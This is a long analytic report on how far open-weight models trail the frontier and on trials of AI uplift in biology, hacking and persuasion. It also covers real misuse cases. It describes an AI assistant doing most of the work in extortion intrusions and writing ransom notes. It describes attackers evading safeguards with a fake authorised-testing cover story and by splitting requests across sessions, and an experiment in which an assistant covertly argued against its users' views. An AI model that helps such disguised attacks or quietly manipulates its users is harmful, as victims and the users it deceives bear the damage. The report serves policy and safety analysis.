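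Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including mathematics and hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu.

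Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results for hacking and for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) is an independent comparison that uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

| Measured by | Test | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months |
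| Epoch AI | Combined index, best open models | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter definition |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | All fields, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly, open models | September 2026 | About 7 months |
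| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of test makes a large difference to the measured lag. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.4, from March, on the Artificial Analysis index, but on CAISI's tests it matched GPT-5.2, from the previous December.

It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's newer figure is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released between January and September 2025, but the lag in Epoch's combined index grew slightly. Neither result refutes the "meek models" argument, under which the gap could grow for several years before it shrinks.

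The lag may also grow and shrink in cycles. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries, describes three eras of language models, in which progress came first from scale, then reasoning, and then agents that carry out long tasks. At the start of each era, one laboratory jumps ahead, and others work out what it did and copy it. If so, an average lag would understate how far behind followers are just after a jump. AISI saw such a jump in hacking ability in April 2026, with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat it.

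Open models can be much cheaper than the older leading closed models they match. AISI compared costs using developers' advertised prices, though what a user pays for an open model depends on who hosts it. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The difference was greater between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at $0.28. But a buyer could also choose a newer, smaller closed model. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which has similar ability, depending on the benchmark. A hostile user may therefore value open weights less for their price than for the fact that nobody can withdraw the model.

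### How much distillation explains

Followers stay this close with far less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Distillation could partly explain how followers keep up.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

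Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official said that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the official attributes the progress mostly to copying, while the other two give Chinese engineers more credit.

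Published scores show that distillation can greatly improve a model's performance. The 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 47 percent on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of the same size on outputs from its own reasoning model, R1, and that version scored 62 percent. A team led by university researchers reached almost 60 percent with only 1,000 training examples. Part of the gain probably comes from the models learning to reason at greater length, which makes each answer more expensive.

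These experiments do not show how much of the leading Chinese models' capability comes from American ones. To find out, outsiders would need to see the training data or observe whether the lag grows after American companies block large-scale copying. If the US official is right, the companies could lengthen the lag by restricting access to their best models, but if distillation is only one of several factors, restrictions would lengthen it less, because followers could still progress through their own research.

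### Large software projects

Most benchmark tasks are short, but some engineers have reported the time and cost of very large jobs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. The work took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the program behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with support from a team, Engineer's Codex reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). The engineer estimated the AI bill at about $120,000, which is no more than 15 cents a line, before salaries. In the engineer's own judgement, made without a comparison group, the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

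Both projects had a working original to copy, so engineers could see what the new program had to do and check whether the two behaved alike. A military project to build something new has no such guide, and its designers may discover what they need only after soldiers have tried an early version. A state that wants to replace foreign software it already uses is closer to GitHub's position.

Followers are also far behind at rewriting programs in another language. CAISI tested this with a private benchmark, PortBench, and found that the versions written by GLM-5.2, an open model, passed 41.7 percent of the hidden checks, compared with 80.1 percent for Mythos Preview. The gap was much smaller on GPQA Diamond, a science exam, where the two models scored 91.4 and 92.9 percent.

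### From a test score to a military effect

Developers can tune a model to well-known tests or publish only the results that flatter it. DeepSeek's V4 Pro appeared about two months behind the American leaders in the company's own data, but about eight months behind in CAISI's tests. CAISI, a US government body, has its own interest in the comparison, but it committed to its set of tests in advance and included private ones. According to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026), Zhipu said in August 2026 that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark. Epoch's broader hacking index later placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier. These results could both be true, since a model can lead on one benchmark and trail on most others.

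Another source of error is that the index leaves out unreleased models. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety, business or competitive reasons, so the true gap may be larger than the index shows. A government with access to such a model is further ahead than outsiders can measure. The index also leaves out any model an army has adapted in secret, which might be better at its one military task than its general scores suggest.

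Even in a fair test, overall scores can obscure which models can complete an attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test of models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, earned 32 percent of the available points, many of them for partial progress, but never reached the final stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

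The same assessment included a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most capable models completed it in six and seven. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can try many networks, but not for one who needs to disable a particular target on a particular day. The simulation was also easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, setting off an alarm had no penalty, and the designers had built in a route for the attacker.

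A later experiment came closer to real conditions because it used real software. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The victim would have to click once. The model did the hard technical part cheaply, but an attacker would still have to reach the intended victim and make use of the access.

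High scores do not guarantee useful work, even from the most advanced models. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

A cheaper model also does not reduce the other costs of an attack. Suppose that AI accounts for a tenth of the cost of a drone strike, and the drone, explosives, images and crew account for the rest. A 13-fold fall in the price of AI would make the strike about 9 percent cheaper, and free AI would save less than one further percentage point. The saving is much greater in hacking, where skilled people's time is a large part of the cost and a model can do some of their work.

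## Controlled trials of what AI adds to a person's ability

Benchmarks measure what a model can do alone, but a person usually has to act on its advice. Uplift trials give a model to some participants and withhold it from others to test whether it makes people more capable. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that "uplift study" is a loose label because it doesn't specify the study's design, what was measured, or whether AI helped.

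### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about. These are often novices, because a model that could replace years of training would greatly increase the number of possible attackers. They randomly assign participants to a group with AI or a comparison group, so that the groups should differ only by chance apart from their access to AI. The comparison group can usually use the ordinary internet, but with AI tools blocked. Ideally, the judges who decide whether the work succeeded do not know which group it came from.

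Researchers can report uplift as the difference between the AI group's success rate, p₁, and the comparison group's, p₀, or as the ratio p₁/p₀. If success rises from 2 to 8 percent in one trial and from 20 to 80 percent in another, both trials show a fourfold uplift, but 92 percent of the AI group still fails in the first.

The result also depends on what the comparison group may use. Suppose 10 percent of people succeed with the internet alone, 25 percent with a good open-weight model and 30 percent with the newest closed model. The uplift from the newest model is 20 percentage points compared with the internet alone, but only 5 compared with the open model. The larger figure measures how much AI as a whole has changed what people can do, and the smaller one measures how much a company could prevent by withholding its newest model. Anthropic measures biological and chemical uplift against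 the tools available in 2023, which keeps the standard fixed as models improve, but a group planning an attack today can download models far better than anything from 2023.

### Biology on paper

Early trials found that AI added little to people's ability. In a 2024 study for the research institute RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked 36 people, from novices to experts, to play attackers and plan a biological attack on paper. Some used only the internet, while others also used one of two language models. One model's users scored slightly below the internet-only participants and the other's slightly above, and neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. The models also refused some requests, so the results reflected the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge.

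Newer models made a large difference to written work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave eight sets of hard biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Ten alternated between working with and without models, and the other 47 worked in only one condition. People with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with the internet alone. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, was 2.63 to 6.87.

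Novices using models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. This may overstate how well the novices did, because they had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were failing to get the best answers from the models or to recognise them.

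The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) obtained a similar result with a more practical written task. Non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus as those using the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that laboratory work has since shown that model-written procedures can be feasible, and that the best models are up to 90 percent better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot experiments.

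### Biology in the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial gave a much less dramatic result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) assigned 77 novices to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The researchers had switched off the models' safety filters. The participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They succeeded on the main measure if they grew human cells, assembled DNA and produced a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy.

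Four people in the AI group completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), as did five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial gives no sign that AI helped people finish, but nine successes are too few to rule out that AI more than doubled their chances.

AI may have helped with growing cells, the easiest of the three tasks. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier and with fewer attempts. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 percent of the AI group and 62.5 percent of the internet group succeeded, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is weaker evidence because the people who kept attending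 may have differed between the two groups.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of these steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached the step. After the trial, they pooled the evidence on all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore plausible, but not a fourfold benefit like the one in the written trial.

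Most forecasters had expected higher success rates than the trial found. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 30 people with outstanding forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, taken before the results came out. The forecasters predicted that 12 percent of participants would complete the three tasks with the internet and 27 percent with AI. The trial's researchers had planned for still higher rates, so the trial was too small. At the success rate they observed, it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

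### Why the paper and laboratory results differ

Even with a correct written answer, much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, such as how healthy cells look or how to handle equipment without contaminating a sample. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show movements that text only describes. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot that also compared novices with and without AI, similarly identifies the interaction between AI, people and equipment as a likely point of failure.

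Novices also struggle to notice when a model is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group placed its first orders sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to order the right items. Benchmarks rarely reveal this problem, because experts write the questions in precise technical language and a computer checks the answer.

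Participants in the AI group varied widely in how much they used AI, and 40 percent of them never uploaded an image to a model. Better training in using models might have improved the group's results. But heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter users, so more use alone would probably not have helped.

The comparison group's performance also limited how much uplift the trial could find. More than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells, although specialists had expected this to be hard without a teacher. The virus task was so hard that few people succeeded with or without AI. A trial is most informative when the task is difficult but achievable, and researchers cannot be sure how difficult a task is until people try it.

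### Trials with trained scientists

A state or well-funded group can hire trained people, so AI may help it more or less than it helps a novice. Anthropic has run small trials with trained people before releasing models. In the trial described in its April 2026 system card, a report that accompanies a new model, biologists with doctorate-level training but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a difficult virus. Scientists had already published the method. Graders checked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

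| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical errors, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. The groups worked under slightly different conditions, so the apparent decline from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may mean little. Nobody wrote a complete procedure, and the best attempt had two critical errors. A drop from 5.6 errors to 4.3 is progress, but a procedure with either number of errors would not work. The model also did about as well alone as with a trained biologist. Similarly, the novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial added little to what their models could do alone.

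In a later exercise, described in the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using the model and asked each pair to plan a defence of rice against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three did not. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Each pair had 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. This is the largest time saving in any of these trials, but it rests on the graders' judgement because nobody did the task without the model.

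When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with five pairs and Mythos 5.1, the specialists scored slightly higher, although graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. The specialists were better at spotting small technical problems. In other tests of the same model, people who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors, while less expert users carried them into their plans. In the June chemistry tests, too, the model could contribute more when users had more expertise.

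AI can therefore narrow the gap in planning between generalists and specialists, but it is still more useful to people who can check its work. Anthropic sells these models and designs the trials itself, and most of the groups are too small to show how large the benefit is. The flaws that remained in the plans are still informative, because independent experts found them in work by trained people using some of the strongest models then available.

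### Hacking

AI might seem more useful for hacking than for laboratory work, because a person can copy a model's output straight into a computer. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a trial commissioned by AISI, tested how much models help people below expert level. The trial split 157 people evenly between working with and without AI. They had to complete three simulated attacks, each a chain of linked tasks.

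In most comparisons, AI produced no statistically significant increase in completed attacks. Almost nobody finished the harder attack chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical experience, so novices may have gained more. Novices benefited most on the first questions, which suggests that AI helped people get started but helped less with the later stages.

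Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not statistically significant either, and they are hard to interpret. Random assignment made the two groups comparable at the start, but those who finished may not be, because AI may have enabled some weaker participants to finish. Half of the AI users also had requests refused, and 40 percent of those users had to ask at least three more times. An open-weight model modified to remove refusals would not have caused this delay.

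Models can now do much more of the work themselves. In the simulated network attack described in the previous section, the two most capable models succeeded in more than half of their attempts. A trial in which a novice directs every step may therefore miss the change that matters most to an attacker, who could hand the whole task to the model.

### Open and covert persuasion

Governments and armed groups also try to influence people, and they can use a model to converse with their targets directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and then rated their agreement again. Comparison groups chatted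 with AI about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000, yet AI beat them by 4.6 points (95 percent interval 3.1 to 6.1). Coaching with the AI that had defeated them did not significantly improve their results. If each persuader let the model write the messages, an ordinary person would gain about 8 points and an elite debater fewer than 5. AI therefore offers more to untrained persuaders than to experts, although the experiments did not test people and models working together.

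The AI's advantage came largely from writing faster and at greater length. It wrote an average of 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

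In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity. About four and a half months later, neither type of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

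The participants described above had all agreed to a long conversation about a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people during ordinary use. They built a general-purpose assistant, let participants get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

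The covert campaign shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95 percent interval from zero to 0.069), while the open conversation shifted it by 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412). These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on whether to support a payment of $1,500 a month.

The covert assistant had few chances to argue its case. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it mention basic income. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to prompt relevant conversations, but 40 percent of users never encountered the subject. If the campaign had no effect on those people, its average effect on the rest was about 0.057 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the open conversation's effect. Lack of exposure therefore explains part of the difference, and the assistant's mild arguments probably explain much of the rest.

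A small average effect could still matter in a close vote if a company or government controlled an assistant with millions of users. The company or government would have to maintain the campaign for weeks without users noticing. This experiment could not distinguish a change of 1 percentage point from zero.

### Why a null result may date quickly

Every trial tests the models that exist when it begins. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days.

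| Trial | Published | Some of the models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory biology | February 2026 | o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, written biology | February 2026 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 |
| Anthropic, virus procedure | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview |
| Aguirre and colleagues, hacking | May 2026 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
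| Hackenburg and colleagues, open persuasion | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 |
| Velez and colleagues, covert persuasion | November 2026 | DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 5 |

All of these trials predate stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The hacking trial ended in January 2026, before AISI observed a jump in models' hacking ability in April. In August, Anthropic wrote that its Fable 5 model could give a malicious actor in biology significant uplift, meaning capabilities they could not find elsewhere.

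Medical research also lags behind model releases. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before the results came out. A researcher who worked on the laboratory trial argued in a 2026 post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that policy needs more in-depth studies, although these often do not fit into companies' release schedules. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier.

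Repeating a trial with a newer model will not necessarily overturn a null result. In November 2026, all 13 models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) beat the human-expert score on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens. On a virology test, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro tied for third with 52 percent, against 21.1 percent for experts. But o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on the same virology test, and novices who used it in the laboratory still rarely finished. If novices fail because they lack manual skill or cannot spot their mistakes, a model that scores higher on written questions may not help them. A model that could watch through a camera and correct their technique might help more.

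### From one step to a whole operation

AI can make a person much more likely to complete one step of an operation while the whole operation remains very unlikely to succeed. Suppose an operation has five independent steps, all of which must succeed. Four each have a 50 percent chance of success, and AI raises the fifth from 10 to 60 percent. The chance of completing the operation rises sixfold, but only from 0.6 to 3.8 percent.

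Small improvements on every step can have a larger effect on the whole operation. If all five steps start at a 50 percent chance of success and AI raises each to 70 percent, the chance of completing the operation rises from about 3 to 17 percent. In a trial of only one step, such an improvement could seem modest. This is one reason to take seriously the slightly greater progress the laboratory participants made on almost every step, even though few of them reached the end.

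The trials also supply things that a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and the materials, and simplified some of the tasks. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part in the conversations. Anthropic's graders judged written plans, and the company acknowledges in its April system card that there is a significant gap between having even a perfect procedure and carrying it out.

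A group that has equipment, money and trained staff but lacks one piece of expertise could gain much more from help with a single step than novices could. Neither laboratory trial measured that gain, because both recruited novices.

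## Cases of armed groups and criminals

Armed groups were using commercial drones years before capable AI models existed, so drones offer the longest real-world record of what a cheap dual-use product can do for a weak actor.

### Commercial drones

In 2017 the Islamic State, a jihadist group that held territory in Iraq and Syria, dropped an explosive from a drone onto a residential complex in Iraq and injured three people. *Democratizing Harm* (Kreps 2021) cites a count of 440 armed drone attacks by non-state groups. Ninety-nine percent of them occurred between August 2016 and March 2020, and 433 took place in the Middle East and North Africa. Brookings' *Cascading chaos* uses the same count, which was made before most of the drone attacks in Mexico.

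Mexico's defence ministry recorded 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, according to *Illicit Innovation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. If the second half of 2023 matched the first, the year's total would have been about 520, more than twice that of 2022. Some of the early growth may reflect better recording. Armed drones had appeared by October 2017, when the authorities seized a quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors) carrying a homemade bomb. The Jalisco New Generation Cartel now has a unit of drone operators with its own insignia.

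AI plays little part in the cartels' drone attacks. The cartels mostly buy ordinary quadcopters, fly them over a target and drop hand grenades or improvised bombs. Brookings says that armed groups in general also took up drones without needing AI, but it expects AI to make drone attacks more efficient and lethal.

Guns still kill far more people than drones in both Mexico and Colombia. Colombia reported its first lethal drone attack in July 2024, when a 10-year-old boy died, and drones killed at least 11 people there in the first five months of 2025. According to Firstpost, Mexico's army acknowledged in August 2024 that cartel drones had killed some of its soldiers but did not say how many. The fear drones cause probably matters more to the cartels than the deaths. In 2023, about 600 residents reportedly fled one Mexican town during constant drone attacks. These groups can now empty a town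 or make soldiers unwilling to move without protection, which gives them competitive military capability on a local scale.

The high cost of defence also helps armed groups. A photograph shows a Sinaloa Cartel member with a drone jammer that sells for about $100,000, and Colombia recently paid $25 million for anti-drone systems to protect its military bases. CSIS gives no price for the attacking drones, but if an armed quadcopter cost $2,000, 50 of them would cost as much as that jammer. This comparison overstates the attacker's advantage, because one jammer can stop many drones. Coverage is a greater problem for the defender, since a government would have to protect every village a cartel might attack. CSIS points out that jammers across rural Mexico would cost too much and disrupt civilian communications.

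### Skills from war zones

Armed groups also need people who can fly drones under fire. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) looks at what such groups have learned from wars and concludes that human skill has so far spread beyond war zones, but AI knowledge has not.

The evidence on how these groups acquire skill is mixed. Cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones, but the reports date from 2025, long after attacks in Mexico had begun to rise. Ukraine also reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to the Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham. But the group had been making its own drones since 2019, and according to the same reporting, Ukraine's help played only a modest role. War on the Rocks adds that Latin American gangs develop their own tactics, including the use of underwater drones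 by Colombian gangs.

Ukrainian units now use software that lets one operator pick a target while several drones coordinate the strike. Kempkey and colleagues found no sign of this software reaching armed groups. If it did, it could make jamming, a common defence, less effective. Many jammers cut the radio link between pilot and drone, and a drone that recognises its target by itself needs that link less. The software would be easier to pass on than a pilot's experience, so the lack of known transfers up to August 2026 is weak evidence about later years.

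### One operator and seventeen organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

Claude searched for vulnerable systems, helped the criminal break in, disguised malicious programs and sorted the stolen files. It then analysed the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic reported extensive thefts but did not mention any payment, so it is unclear whether the criminal made money.

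The criminal supplied a file of preferred methods, rules for choosing targets and a cover story that presented the work as authorised security testing. Anyone who can write such a file probably knows how an intrusion works. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes an interview in which Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that one sophisticated person could now do what would otherwise have taken a team. The case is therefore better evidence that AI saves work for experienced criminals than that it turns beginners into experts. Anthropic relies on other cases for the second claim, in which people with few technical skills developed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

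### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of them involved criminals, an activist and a weapons workshop.

| Who | What Claude did | What they already had | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Nearly all the work in one theft through a software supplier | Stolen logins and an established method of extortion | They took data belonging to about 200 of the supplier's customers |
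| A lone French-speaking activist | Helped find and exploit flaws in websites, and helped build a search engine for stolen personal data | Stolen access to Claude, which paid for a month of work | The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
| A Russian-speaking criminal | Helped attack about 30 AI companies in four days | Experience of breaking into hotel-booking and financial firms | The criminal stole one supplier's AI access keys but never reached the unreleased Claude model they wanted |
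| A weapons cell in northern Yemen | Wrote guidance software for a rocket | Rocket hardware and engineering expertise | The test flight apparently failed |

The details support a narrower claim than Anthropic's conclusion that AI has removed the skill advantage of state-backed hackers over lone criminals, which led CyberScoop's coverage. None of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack, and most began with stolen passwords, known flaws or deceptive messages. People still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results. In October 2025, OpenAI had similarly reported seeing no evidence that attackers were using its models to produce novel offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew (2025).

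Even a familiar attack can do more damage when it becomes faster and cheaper. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Defenders who once had days to notice an intruder may now have only a few hours. Lower labour costs also make it worthwhile for criminals to attack small organisations they would previously have ignored.

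The activist is the clearest example of a single person achieving a political effect. They stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, combined stolen data with older leaks, and published a service that let anyone search by name for people linked to a political movement. Anthropic believes AI made this person as capable as a far better-resourced attacker. But it does not establish how skilled the activist was beforehand, so AI may have contributed less than it appears.

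Online fraud needs less technical skill. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT to write scripts, translate and keep victims talking. They already ran scams, and ChatGPT improved their language and saved them time.

An influence campaign can produce articles cheaply and still attract few readers. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to a French advertising agency that appears to have sold political influence to paying clients. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest. The agency had no recruited audience, unlike the researchers in the persuasion trials. The influence campaigns in Anthropic's report that reached the most real people had state media to distribute their material.

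### A rocket test in Yemen

The Yemeni cell was closer than the others to having a conventional weapon. It was working on a guided rocket controlled by the kind of computer found in phones, and on two longer-range missile programmes, one with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres. Its members used Claude in place of human software engineers. They had one copy write code, another do research and a third review the first one's work. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the members hid the purpose of others and split the work across sessions.

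Within hours, the cell returned to Claude to find out why the test had failed. A single failure proves little, since established weapons programmes have failed tests too, but it shows that flight testing was still expensive. Claude could rewrite the software in minutes, while each new flight required another rocket and a place to launch it. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the cell had built simulation tools that ran without Claude. The ban removed a source of help, but it also stopped Anthropic from seeing what the cell did next.

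### Plots in which the attacker used AI

Broekaert and Webber (2025) report in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* that terrorists' use of AI for planning rose noticeably that year. The news article *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* mentions attacks and foiled plots in the United States, Canada, Israel and Finland. Kempkey and colleagues reviewed the evidence from 2025 and found little sign that AI had produced better results than older methods would have.

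Two of the deadliest or best-documented cases show why it is hard to be sure.

- **New Orleans, January 2025.** An attacker inspired by the Islamic State drove a truck into a crowd and killed 14 people, a toll given in The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025). He had scouted the area with smart glasses, Broekaert and Clarke report. A phone could have filmed the same streets, and the weapon was a truck, so the attack would probably have been just as deadly without the glasses.
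- **Delhi, November 2025.** Indian investigators allege that the main suspect in a bombing, who had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an explosive rocket. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* quotes the charge sheet. The allegation does not establish that the chatbot's answers went into the bomb that exploded, or that the videos would have been insufficient.

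In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, Wells (2025) examined why terrorists had been relatively slow to adopt AI. In a passage that Kempkey and colleagues quote, he found that no public case seemed to involve a capability that would have been hard to obtain another way.

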